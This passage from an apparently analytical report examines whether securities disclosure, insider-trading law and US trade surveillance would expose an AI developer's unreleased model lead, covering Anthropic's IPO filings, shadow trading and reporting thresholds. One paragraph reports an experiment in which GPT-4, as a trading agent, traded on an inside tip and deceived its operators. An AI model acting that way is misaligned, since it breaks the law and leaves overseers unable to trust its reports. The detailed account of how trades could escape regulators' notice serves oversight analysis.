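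| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic told readers about faster research |
|---|---|---|
| August | Safety report | Leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than a factor of two |
| October 26 | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| November 2 | First amendment | It might "imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration in the past until after it happened |
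| November 9 | Technical report on Mythos 5.2 | That model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models |
| November 19 | None | Trading began |

Zinner found no separate announcement of the November 10 decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. So a securities filing under a 1933 law seems to have been the first place the public could read that one of the leading developers thought AI was doubling the pace of its research. The disclosure came nine days before trading began, and it is good evidence that existing rules can bring important facts about internal AI to light.

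But conditions favoured disclosure. Anthropic was going public, when liability for omissions is strictest, and it had devised and published the threshold itself. In October it told investors that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. After deciding in November that it had met the threshold, it would have taken a serious legal risk by staying silent, and the second amendment drops the October sentence. A developer with no such policy would have had no statement to correct. It is also unclear whether the SEC asked for any of this. Rijo describes the first amendment as an update to the accounts rather than a response to comments from SEC staff. Outsiders couldn't yet check in early December, because the SEC waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before publishing its correspondence with the company.

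Anthropic also left out much of what a reader would need. Zinner points out that it doesn't say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR, the evaluator that read the unredacted safety report, thought the public version understated the speed-up. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that. METR published its findings on November 5, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised them as showing development at around twice the speed of a year earlier. For a few days, the public could learn more about the pace of Anthropic's research from METR than from Anthropic's prospectus.

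The prospectus's length is another obstacle. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section alone runs to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Reading it would take close to five hours at an ordinary pace. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to 20% of the shares were for individual investors, few of whom will have read it all. Still, Rijo quoted the new warning within a day of the first amendment, and Zinner wrote about the second amendment within two days. A few specialists who compare versions may be enough to bring a buried sentence to public attention, at least when the company is as famous as Anthropic.

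Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He thinks the prospectus plays down the dangers, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic hopes to run millions of copies of Claude at once and warns that human reviewers may not keep up with them. The prospectus also discloses that the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from the company in October, which shows that a filing for investors can expose another agency's inquiry.

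Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is most specific about who controls the company. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and it is held by a company whose initial members are the seven co-founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The filing therefore narrows down who could direct a secret project, but outside shareholders don't have the votes to make those people reveal one.

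These statements would not show that a developer had used its internal model to trade, lobby or choose takeover targets. They mostly concern how Anthropic builds AI, and they help an investigator by making the lead itself public. From now on, disclosure of a lead will depend on regular reports, which are slow. Anthropic marked itself as a "non-accelerated filer", the category with the longest deadlines, and its amended prospectus already covered the third quarter. Its first regular report is therefore likely to be the annual one, due by March 31, 2027. By then the internal model that Kaplan described in early December will be more than four months old.

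### Enforcement against companies that overstate their AI

Almost all cases about AI disclosure so far have involved exaggerated claims. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors who had put more than $40 million into the company. Saniger had told them that the app used AI to complete purchases without human help. According to prosecutors, overseas contractors were doing the work by hand, and the rate of automation was effectively zero. Nate was private, so the case confirms that private developers can't lie to their investors either. Three months earlier the SEC had settled with Presto Automation, a listed company whose AI was supposed to take drive-through orders but needed human help with most of them. The two investment advisers that settled in 2024 had also exaggerated their use of AI.

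No comparable case seems to exist against a company for making its AI look weaker than it was, though the SEC's rules would allow one. According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the agency's head of enforcement said in autumn 2026 that its lawyers were looking for companies that fail to properly disclose their use of AI. That wording is broad enough to cover a developer that hides a strong model, but the cases so far suggest the SEC is mainly looking for exaggeration.

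The imbalance has ordinary causes. Investors who buy because of a company's exaggerations lose money when the shares eventually fall, and they complain. When a company hides good news, the only losers are people who sell before the shares rise, and they may never learn why the price went up. The company can also usually claim that it was protecting a trade secret.

The closest precedent is probably the SEC's case against Texas Gulf Sulphur. As rumours of a major ore strike spread in April 1964, the company issued a press release calling them premature, then announced the strike four days later. A court found the release misleading. The SEC could bring the same kind of case against an AI developer that publicly dismissed reports of a powerful internal model, but it would first have to know that the reports were true.

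An employee could report the lead to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. However, the reward depends on a successful enforcement action, and if the company has simply never mentioned its lead, there may be no violation to report.

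## Whether trading on one's own AI lead is illegal

A developer that can legally keep an unreleased model secret could still break the law by trading on that secret. In the United States, whether it does depends on whose shares it trades and where its information came from. It can't use the secret to buy its own shares, but it probably can use it to bet against another company whose business the model will damage, even if the bet makes billions.

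### Why knowing more isn't enough

The SEC and federal prosecutors bring insider-trading cases mainly under Rule 10b-5, the general anti-fraud rule. As Manabat points out in *Artificial Insider*, the rule never mentions insider trading, so the courts have had to decide when trading without disclosing what one knows is deceptive. The Supreme Court answered most of that question between 1980 and 1997.

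Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York printer that produced takeover documents. The bidders left out the companies' names until the last moment, but he worked out who the targets were, bought their shares and made about $30,000. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). He knew more than the people who sold to him, but he had no duty to tell them what he knew because they had placed no trust in him. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983) the Court cleared Raymond Dirks, an analyst whose clients had sold shares in an insurance company after a former officer told him that the company was a fraud. Dirks could be liable only if the officer had breached a duty by tipping him. The officer hadn't, because he wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing from the tip.

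James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was planning to bid for Pillsbury, a food company. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He had no duty to the people who sold to him, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) that he had defrauded his firm and its client by secretly using information they had trusted him with. Lawyers call this the misappropriation theory. The Court added that if he had told them he planned to trade, he wouldn't have deceived them, and so he wouldn't have violated Rule 10b-5.

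Ayres and Choi (2001), in *Internalizing Outsider Trading*, describe the effect as assigning the right to trade on information to its source. For an unreleased AI lead, that source is the developer.

### Buying its own shares

A company does owe a duty to its own shareholders, and Ayres and Bankman note in *Substitutes for Insider Trading* (2001) that the traditional ban on trading by insiders covers the company itself. Anthropic therefore couldn't lawfully buy back shares on Nasdaq while hiding a model that was about to greatly increase its revenue.

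Private companies face the same limit. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a family-owned drug maker, for buying stock from its own staff at about $16,500 a share while it was negotiating a sale of the company at more than $68,000 a share. A private AI developer that bought its employees' shares cheaply before revealing a breakthrough could face a similar case. The employees would have a strong reason to complain once they learned what the company had known.

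### Shorting the companies a model will hurt

Shorting a share means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. A company might short a firm that its next product will hurt, such as a rival, a supplier, a customer or the maker of a complementary product. Ayres and Bankman call this trading in stock substitutes, because the company trades in other firms' shares when it can't use the same information to trade in its own.

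They conclude that such trading by a company is legal, because the company owes no duty to the other firm's shareholders and can't betray its own confidence. They cite Jay Gould, the 19th-century financier, who set up telegraph companies to compete with Western Union while shorting its shares. They also cite Polaroid, which lost about $300 million of market value in the 1970s when Kodak announced that it would make instant cameras. Four months earlier, the Chicago options exchange had restricted trading in Polaroid options because short positions had built up. Nobody showed that Kodak or its staff were responsible, but somebody may well have been trading on knowledge of Kodak's plans.

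Ayres and Bankman also estimated how much a company could make. In November 1998 Intel reported unexpectedly strong demand for its chips, and eleven companies in a semiconductor index together gained almost $4.5 billion. If Intel had bought 2% of each company beforehand without moving the price, it would have spent about $1.4 billion and made $89 million. Under the most generous of three assumptions, it would have made $778 million, but it would have had to spend $10.7 billion when it had only about $2 billion in cash. All three estimates assume that Intel could have sold the shares without pushing prices down. Lack of cash would be less of an obstacle for Anthropic after its listing.

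Their best guess in 2001 was that companies didn't do this on a large scale, because share prices still jumped when rivals made announcements, which suggested that nobody had fully exploited the news in advance. That is reasonable evidence about companies in general, but we can infer little from it about whether one developer with an unusual lead would avoid doing it.

The two authors disliked the practice even though they thought it legal. It usefully makes prices accurate sooner, but the losses fall on another company's shareholders, who had no say. The authors therefore expected companies to trade this way too much, and wanted them to disclose both their policies and their trades. No general rule requires such disclosure for trades in other companies' shares, apart from the reports of large holdings.

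A developer still couldn't safely trade on what a chip supplier or customer had told it in confidence, because that would be misusing someone else's information. Lying about its model to move another company's shares would be ordinary fraud.

A special rule also covers tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. Once the bidder has taken a substantial step towards the offer, Rule 14e-3 forbids other people to trade in the target's shares while they have material nonpublic information about the offer that they know, or should know, came from the bidder, the target or someone working for either. The SEC doesn't have to prove a breach of duty. But the rule exempts the bidder, so a developer can start buying a target's shares before announcing its own offer. The rule also wouldn't stop a developer whose model had predicted someone else's bid from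 public data alone. Ayres and Bankman point out another gap, that a person who can't buy the target's shares may buy a rival's instead.

### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

In January 2025 several commentators wondered whether someone had just made a fortune by trading on their own AI lead. Liang Wenfeng ran High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to pick shares, and had founded the AI developer DeepSeek in 2023. According to a profile in TechCentral, High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research and supplied it with computing power. On January 20 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and modify. It competed with the leading American models and had apparently cost far less to build.

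A week later, on Monday January 27, investors began to doubt that AI companies would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed. Nvidia, the main supplier, lost $593 billion of market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*).

The columnist Matt Levine described the obvious plan the next day in Money Stuff's *DeepSeek Disruption Has Its Upside* (2025). A developer could build a good model cheaply, short the technology giants, chipmakers and power companies that depend on AI being expensive, then announce the model and give it away. Levine later added that he didn't think this would be insider trading under US law, because neither DeepSeek nor High-Flyer seemed to owe anyone a duty not to trade on information about DeepSeek's own model. He thought the law might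 be less clear in other countries. The investor Bill Ackman, who had publicly speculated about whether High-Flyer's side had bought options against Nvidia, also thought such trading would be legal unless DeepSeek had lied about the model's cost.

Nobody has shown that High-Flyer made such a trade. Levine had no reason to think so, and Ackman was guessing. TechCentral reports that High-Flyer said in 2024 that it would wind down products that bet on shares both rising and falling, and hold only positions that gain when shares rise. That makes a short position less likely, though an announcement about clients' funds wouldn't rule out a private trade by an affiliate.

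High-Flyer was also fairly small. It managed about 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), whereas shorting 2% of Nvidia would have taken a position of around $70 billion. A $1 billion short would have made about $170 million, because the shares fell 17% that day. Options could have made much more from the same outlay.

Even under a stricter law, the dates would have made a case hard to prosecute. R1 had been public for a week when Nvidia fell, and DeepSeek had released its predecessor, V3, in December. Anyone who shorted Nvidia that week, including a fund that knew DeepSeek's work well, could have been relying only on public information that other investors had been slow to understand.

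High-Flyer has since bought stakes in Chinese technology companies before they listed, including the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to Channelchek's *DeepSeek’s Founder Is Playing a Different Game With His Hedge Fund*. These purchases might reflect what DeepSeek knows about its future hardware, or just a fund manager's view that Chinese chipmakers will do well.

### Employees who trade without permission

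An engineer who secretly shorts a software company after seeing the developer's next model is in much the same position as O'Hagan. Ayres and Bankman think such a trade is illegal if the employer forbids it and legal if the employer expressly allows it, but that the law is unclear when the contract doesn't address it. Donald, in *Trading in Substitute Securities*, argues that trades of this kind are presumptively illegal under the misappropriation theory.

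The main test case is that of Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, who learned in August 2016 that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes he bought options on Incyte, another drug company, and he made about $107,000 after its shares rose on the news. The SEC argued that he had misused his employer's information, relying largely on a Medivation policy that barred staff from using such information to trade in "another publicly traded company". A jury found him liable in April 2024. The judge upheld the verdict that September and imposed the maximum penalty, $321,197.40, according to Proskauer's *Court Upholds SEC’s Victory in “Shadow Trading” Case* (2024).

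Panuwat appealed, and three Ninth Circuit judges heard the case on June 11, 2026. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that they were skeptical of both sides. The policy went on to list collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors, and Panuwat argued that Incyte was none of these. Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's broader reading a "stretch". Judge Jacqueline Nguyen suggested that the SEC might still win if it had any evidence that the companies competed. Akin Gump thought the most Panuwat could hope for was a new trial, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled since. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* notes that if the court upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory.

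Even a complete victory for the SEC would not restrict a developer's own trades, because Panuwat's duty was to his employer. A few executives who controlled a developer might try to exploit this by giving themselves permission to trade. After *O'Hagan* they would probably have to tell the board, and shareholders could still sue them under state law for taking profits that belonged to the company. That problem largely disappears if the company makes the trade and keeps the profit.

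Such trading by employees may be fairly common. *Shadow Trading* (Mehta, Reeb and Zhao, 2019) found that before a company released important news, the shares of its business partners and competitors showed more signs of informed trading. This pattern suggests that someone knew the news in advance, but it doesn't identify the trader.

Staff who want to sell their own company's shares might almost never be free of material nonpublic information if the company always has a better model in testing. Rule 10b5-1 lets them arrange sales in advance through a written plan, which they must adopt in good faith when they have no such information. Directors and officers must then wait at least 90 days before the first sale, and other employees at least 30. The 90-day wait is about as long as Anthropic's internal lead, roughly estimated at two to three months, so a model that directors and officers didn't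 know about when they adopted their plans might be released before their shares are sold. Listed companies must report when directors and officers adopt these plans, and must publish their insider-trading policies. Anthropic's policy could therefore show whether its staff may trade in rivals' shares, but it needn't disclose whether Anthropic itself trades in them.

### Prediction markets and commodities

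Prediction markets let people bet on questions such as which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) treats many of these bets as derivatives, and its anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, closely follows Rule 10b-5. An employee who uses the company's secrets to bet on a launch date therefore risks a misappropriation case. OpenAI reportedly fired an employee in early 2026 for using confidential company information on prediction markets.

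The developer itself has more freedom. When the CFTC adopted the rule in 2011, it accepted that people may trade on private information they obtained lawfully. Commodity markets couldn't work otherwise, because farmers and oil companies use them to hedge based on what they know about their own business. By the same reasoning, a developer planning an enormous data centre could buy electricity futures before announcing it.

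A developer would take more risk by betting on its own launch dates. Exchanges may ban traders who know or control the result, and delaying a launch to win a bet could count as manipulation. These markets also involve much less money than the stock market. An employee's careless bets would probably do more to help outsiders spot a coming launch than to help a developer make money.

### Forecasts from public data

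A developer breaks no insider-trading rule if it uses its unreleased model to analyse company accounts, satellite images and news reports, then buys shares based on the model's forecasts. The forecasts are secret and may be very valuable, but the developer produced them itself. An investment bank's analysts do the same work more slowly. The developer could also make many small bets this way, which would make the most of its lead.

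A developer would find it hard to limit its trading system to public data, because businesses give AI models contracts, draft accounts and merger plans. If the developer let the system see that material, it would probably be misusing its customers' secrets. The orders might look exactly the same either way, so investigators would need records of what the model had read, and perhaps of what influenced its decision.

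The model might also trade on information it may not legally use, without anyone telling it to. Manabat describes an experiment by Apollo Research in which GPT-4, acting as a trading agent under pressure, traded on an inside tip and then deceived its operators about it. GPT-4 is an old model and the company was simulated, but the experiment shows that a developer's instructions are poor evidence of what its trading system did. Rule 10b-5 requires proof of intent, and it is unclear how prosecutors would prove it if no person at the company knew about the tip.

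### The stricter European rule

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids anyone to trade on information that they know, or ought to know, is inside information, even if they breach no duty by trading. Inside information is precise, nonpublic information that relates directly or indirectly to a company or its securities and would probably have a significant effect on their price. The UK kept much the same rule after leaving the EU.

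A developer's plan to release a cheap model could meet that definition for a chipmaker's shares, because the plan relates to the chipmaker at least indirectly. The regulation protects people who use only the knowledge that they have decided to trade, since otherwise nobody could buy a large holding in stages. That exception covers a decision to buy or sell securities, but it doesn't obviously cover a decision to launch a product that will make someone else's securities fall.

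On its wording alone, EU law would probably prohibit the trade Levine described if it took place before the launch. A developer could reasonably argue that its plans were too uncertain to count as precise information, or that nobody could have known they would move share prices. DeepSeek's case would support the second argument, because Nvidia's shares didn't fall sharply until a week after R1 came out. No well-known European case seems to settle whether a company may short its rivals before launching a product.

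Europe too generally allows trading on forecasts made from public data. According to the regulation's preamble, research and estimates based on such data aren't normally inside information. The stricter rule would therefore apply to a developer that traded on its launch plans, but not to one that traded on its model's analysis of public data.

### Whether an investigator would have a case

| Trade | United States | European Union | Would a US investigator have a case? |
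|---|---|---|---|
| Developer buys its own shares while hiding important good news | Illegal | Illegal, apart from a safe harbour for announced buybacks | Yes |
| Developer shorts a company that its next model will hurt | Probably legal | Probably illegal before the launch, but untested | Probably not |
| Employee does the same without permission | Probably illegal, with the main case on appeal | Probably illegal before the launch | Yes, if the information was material |
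| Developer trades on its model's forecasts from public data | Legal | Legal | No |

US law is weakest against the trades that could make an AI developer the most money. If SEC staff traced a large, well-timed bet against a software company to a developer, they could demand documents and might learn a lot about its unreleased model. But if the developer had used only its own information and told no lies, the staff would have no violation to charge and would normally keep what they had learned confidential.

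The SEC occasionally publishes a report on an investigation without charging anyone. It did so in 2017 over the DAO, an investment fund built on cryptocurrency, but it thought the fund had broken the law by selling unregistered securities. It would have much less reason to publish a report on a lawful trade, particularly if the report would reveal a company's trade secrets.

An employee's illegal trade is more likely to expose the lead. To prove that the information was material, the SEC would have to explain what the employee knew, and its complaint would normally be public. Even if a developer hid its own trading, its model could be described in court because an engineer had made $100,000 from an illegal trade. But the description might come very late. The SEC sued Panuwat in 2021, five years after he bought the options.

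## Whether trades and positions would be noticed

Someone has to notice a developer's trades before anyone can ask whether they were lawful. Regulators can see almost every order for shares and options listed in the United States within two days. But most screening is designed to find people who traded just before news, most public reports of large holdings leave out short sales and swaps, and none of these records includes the reason for a trade. A developer that used an unreleased model to invest might therefore go unnoticed despite leaving plenty of data.

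### From an order to a name

If a developer tells its broker to buy shares in a chipmaker, the broker and the exchange both report the order to a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. The SEC ordered its creation in 2012, after regulators had taken months to reconstruct the 2010 "flash crash". It covers US-listed shares and options, and shares traded over the counter, and tracks each order from the customer's instruction through every change and cancellation to the final trade. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), the database received 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 610 billion per trading day.

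Brokers and exchanges must report each day's activity by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, much faster than any company filing arrives. Regulators can read the raw data a day after that, and a corrected version with each order's history linked by the sixth day after the trade.

The audit trail leaves out futures, bonds, swaps, cryptocurrencies, shares in private companies and anything traded on a foreign exchange. If a developer bought electricity futures, or a Korean chipmaker's shares in Seoul, the trades would not appear in it, though other regulators collect their own data on some of these markets.

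The Consolidated Audit Trail also no longer holds customers' names. The original plan would have stored them, but critics worried about privacy and theft by hackers, so the SEC cut the customer data in stages. In 2020 it dropped the requirement to collect individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it dropped the requirement to collect Americans' names, addresses and birth years. In January 2026 it extended this change to foreigners and companies, and let the operators delete the customer details they had already collected.

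The 2026 change matters most for an AI developer, which would probably trade as a company. Regulators can still follow a customer across several brokers, because the system gives each customer a code. But the audit trail would not show a name such as "Anthropic" or "OpenAI", so regulators would need a reason to ask a broker who made a particular set of trades. They usually ask through an older system called electronic blue sheets. The broker's answer includes the customer's name and taxpayer number, but covers only completed trades. If the developer had traded through a fund or a shell company, regulators might get only that entity's name.

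The SEC also now lets the operators delete most of the data after three years, sooner than before. The agency took about five years to sue Matthew Panuwat over his Incyte options. Brokers keep their own trade records longer, but those don't show the whole market.

Much of the cutting is due to cost. The SEC estimated in 2016 that the system would cost about $56 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was $248 million. The operators have since cut the 2026 budget to $156 million. A federal appeals court struck down one method of dividing the cost in 2025, and industry groups are challenging its replacement. FINRA (2026), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, whose subsidiary runs the database, agreed in June that the SEC should review the database's funding and governance.

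In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it, and to fund it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that brokers and exchanges would keep supplying much the same data, and that the public can comment until January 25, 2027. If the proposal goes through, coverage might hardly change, but the system would depend on continued funding from Congress.

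### Screening works backwards from news

FINRA and the exchanges run automated screens over these data. An insider-trading review usually starts with an announcement that moved a share price, such as a takeover or surprising results. Analysts look for accounts that made unusual and profitable trades shortly beforehand, and ask the brokers who owns those accounts. They also ask the company for a list of everyone who knew the news in advance. If an account owner is on that list, or is linked to someone on it by, for example, a shared address or a former employer, FINRA refers the matter to the SEC, which can demand documents and testimony.

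If the developer never announces its lead, investigators may have no event to match to its trading profits. For example, an internal model might correctly forecast that a software company will slowly lose its customers, and the developer might short the shares. The price would then fall over a year as the customers left, and investigators would have no announcement to work back from and no list of people who knew about it.

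Even a public launch could point the analysts to the wrong company. If a developer's new model makes a software company's shares fall, the software company can truthfully report that none of its staff knew about the launch beforehand. Someone would have to think of asking the developer for a list of people who knew. The need to do so would be fairly obvious if the shares fell within minutes of the launch, but less so in a case like DeepSeek's, where Nvidia's shares took a week to react.

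A unit in the SEC's enforcement division also looks for traders who have been right suspiciously often across many unrelated events. This gives the SEC a better chance of finding a developer with a run of unexplained successes, particularly if the developer makes a few large bets. It would work much less well against many small bets. In the earlier example, a model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.02 with the outcomes. If forecasts and outcomes are normally distributed, the model gets the direction right with probability ½ + arcsin(0.02)/π, or 50.6% of the time. Over ten thousand independent bets it would win about 5,064, compared with the 5,000 expected by chance, and luck alone often produces a difference of 50 or more. The developer could earn an exceptional return without any single trade, or its total number of wins, looking suspicious.

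Brokers do their own monitoring and must report suspicious activity confidentially to the Treasury. A broker knows its customer's name from the start, so it might wonder why an AI company had suddenly begun to trade so well. But profitable trading isn't suspicious in itself, and a developer could split its orders among several brokers.

### Bitcoin and the December 2026 announcement

On Saturday, December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). News of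 what unreleased models could do therefore moved a market on the day it became public.

Nobody appears to have reported an inquiry into trading that took place before the statement, or any evidence that either company or its staff had traded on the findings. Regulators normally keep inquiries confidential, so the lack of a reported one means little this soon. People outside the two developers also knew in advance, because the companies had told the US government first and Britain's cybersecurity agency had received a briefing.

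An inquiry could work back from a clear event, but it would need records from several places. The audit trail covers trades in the shares of listed crypto companies and in listed funds that hold Bitcoin. The CFTC receives daily reports of large positions in Bitcoin futures. Neither covers sales of Bitcoin itself on a foreign exchange.

Prosecutors can still bring cases over such markets. The Block's *DOJ charges Robinhood former engineers with front-running crypto listings on Hyperliquid* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged two former Robinhood engineers with taking positions in crypto tokens in 2025 and 2026 before the brokerage announced that it would list them. Hyperliquid records its trades on a public ledger, and Robinhood's announcements gave investigators dates to compare with the trades. Investigators would often lack both kinds of evidence if a developer traded on its secret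 forecasts.

### How much insider trading goes undetected

Regulators miss most illegal trading even when an announcement follows it. Patrick Augustin, Menachem Brenner and Marti Subrahmanyam examined trading in options on the targets of 1,859 US takeovers announced between 1996 and 2012. Options are a cheap way to bet on a takeover, because a small payment brings a large gain if the share price jumps. The researchers found unusually heavy options trading in the weeks before about a quarter of the announcements. They could attribute less than half of the extra trading to innocent causes such as rumours, speculation or deals that outsiders could have predicted. The SEC had sued over options trading in only about 5% of the takeovers.

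Unusual volume doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, so the gap between 25% and 5% isn't a detection rate. Vinay Patel and Tālis Putniņš tried to estimate one. The share of events that lead to a prosecution is the chance that someone traded illegally multiplied by the chance that the authorities caught them, and outsiders can see only the product. Patel and Putniņš separated the two statistically, using prosecuted cases and factors that should affect one chance but not the other. They estimated that insiders trade illegally ahead of about one in five takeovers and one in twenty quarterly earnings announcements, and that there is at least four times as much of this trading as prosecutions suggest. That puts the detection rate at one in four or less. The estimate depends on the statistical assumptions, and nobody can check it against a full list of offenders.

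I would expect the rate for a developer's trades to be lower still.

Screeners are most familiar with takeovers and earnings, which come with a date, a price jump and a list of insiders. A developer's trades on its model's forecasts may involve none of these. In many cases the trades would also be lawful, as the previous section explained, so even a high detection rate for crimes would be weak evidence of how often regulators would notice them.

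### Reports triggered by size

Several other rules require a report because a position or a trader is large, whatever the reason for trading.

| Report | Reporting threshold | Reporting lag | Who sees it | Does it cover a developer trading its own money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 13F | $100 million of US-listed shares and some related securities | 45 days after the quarter ends, but longer for a new filer | Public | Yes |
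| Schedule 13D or 13G | More than 5% of a listed company's voting shares | Five business days for most non-financial investors | Public | Yes |
| Form 13H | 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month | About ten days | SEC | Yes |
| Large options positions | 200 contracts on the same side of the market in one share | Next business day | FINRA, exchanges and SEC | Yes, through its broker |
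| Form PF | Registered advisers with $150 million in private funds | 60 days after the quarter for the largest hedge-fund advisers, 120 days after the year for most others | Financial regulators | No |
| Form SHO (short positions) | A monthly average of $10 million or 2.5% of a company's shares | 14 days after the month ends, once the rule takes effect | SEC, with totals for the public | Yes, once it takes effect |
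| Futures positions | Varies by contract | Next business day | CFTC, with weekly totals for the public | Yes, through its broker |

The law behind Form 13F covers companies that buy and sell securities for themselves as well as fund managers, though PRIA's *SEC Modernizes Form 13F for Billion-Dollar Stock Portfolio Disclosures* (2025) describes the form as a report by fund managers. Nvidia is one such company, and when its first 13F appeared in February 2024, shares in SoundHound, a small AI company on the list, rose by about two-thirds in a day. So if a developer's holdings did appear on a 13F, people would read it.

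A new filer, however, can get much longer than 45 days. A company that passes $100 million at the end of any month must file its first report by the middle of the following February. If a developer passed that threshold in January 2027, its first 13F would be due on February 14, 2028, and would list only what it held on December 31, 2027. Anything it had bought and sold before that date would never appear.

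Form 13H is harder to avoid, because its threshold of $20 million of trades in a day is low for a large company. The trader must identify itself, whoever controls it and the brokers it uses. The SEC then issues an identification number, which the trader must give to its brokers. The form doesn't list positions, but it could be the most useful of these reports for a regulator, because it would show that an AI developer had become a significant trader. SEC staff would still have to recognize that as unusual, and thousands of banks, funds and trading firms file the same form.

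Form PF does not apply to a developer that trades only its own money. It might matter if the developer had an affiliated hedge fund in the United States, as DeepSeek has in China. In April 2026 the SEC proposed raising the filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion, and the threshold for the more detailed reports required of large hedge-fund advisers from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. Mayer Brown (2026) cites the SEC's estimate that the share of its registered advisers who must file would fall from 70% to 40%, while the share of private-fund assets covered would fall only from 96% to 94%. A fund with $5 billion would still have to file, but in less detail. According to Taft's *SEC and Commodity Futures Trading Commission Reverse Course on Form PF Amendments*, regulators had already postponed an earlier set of changes three times after complaints about the burden.

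The rules on short selling are weaker. The SEC adopted Form SHO, for reporting short positions, in 2023, but after a court told it to reconsider the rule's economic effects, it postponed reporting until January 2028. For now, FINRA publishes twice a month the total number of shares sold short in each company, without naming the investors. In the EU, an investor whose net short position reaches 0.1% of a company's share capital must tell the regulator by the next trading day, and at 0.5% the position becomes public under the investor's name. Swaps count towards both thresholds. The UK has legislated to replace its named public reports with anonymous totals.

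A developer that held enough securities could also count as an investment company under a 1940 law written for funds. The main test is whether investment securities make up more than 40% of its assets, excluding cash and US government debt. A developer with $5 billion of shares would cross that line only if its other assets were worth less than $7.5 billion. One with $50 billion of data centres and other operating assets could hold about $33 billion of shares before the law applied. Developers would have good reason to stay below the line, because registration would force them to publish their holdings and limit their borrowing. A company that crosses it temporarily usually gets a year to fix the problem.

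### A $5 billion position held three ways

A developer's $5 billion position in a hypothetical company worth $125 billion would be 4% of the company, so the 5% rule wouldn't apply. The developer could buy the shares, sell them short, or enter a total return swap, a contract that pays the gain or loss on a share without the holder owning it.

| Form of the position | What the public could see | What US regulators could see |
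|---|---|---|
| Shares | The size of the holding on Form 13F, if the developer still held it on the reporting date | Every order, a large-trader registration, and the developer's name if they asked the broker |
| Short sale | A rise in the total number of shares sold short, without names | The same, with the orders marked as short sales |
| Swaps with five banks | Anonymous reports of swap trades, and perhaps the banks' own shares on their 13Fs | Swap reports that identify the developer, in a different database from the banks' share orders |

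The developer would need fifty trading days to buy $5 billion of shares at $100 million a day. It would have to register as a large trader almost at once, but the public might not learn its name for months. It could ask the SEC to keep the holding off its public 13F while it was still buying. Berkshire Hathaway did this while buying shares in the insurer Chubb, and its stake was worth $6.7 billion when it revealed the purchase in May 2024. Journalists had noticed that Berkshire was hiding something, because it disclosed an omission in its filings and its accounts showed more money in financial shares, but they couldn't tell which company's shares it was buying.

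The public would see even less if the developer sold short. Total short interest would rise by 4% of the company's shares, which is enough for analysts to notice, but they would probably attribute the rise to hedge funds. In the EU, the developer's name would become public once its short position reached 0.5% of the shares.

The swaps would leave the most misleading record. Each bank would promise to pay the developer any gain on $1 billion of shares, and the developer would promise to pay any loss plus a financing fee. If the shares rose by 10%, the banks would owe the developer $500 million in total. The banks would normally buy the shares to protect themselves, and would then appear as the owners. The developer wouldn't have to report the swaps on Form 13F or register as a large trader because of them. Swaps that pay only in cash also wouldn't usually count towards the 5% stake that triggers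 a Schedule 13D filing, unless they gave the developer some control over the votes or a right to acquire the shares, or were part of a plan to evade the rule.

### What Situational Awareness's filings revealed

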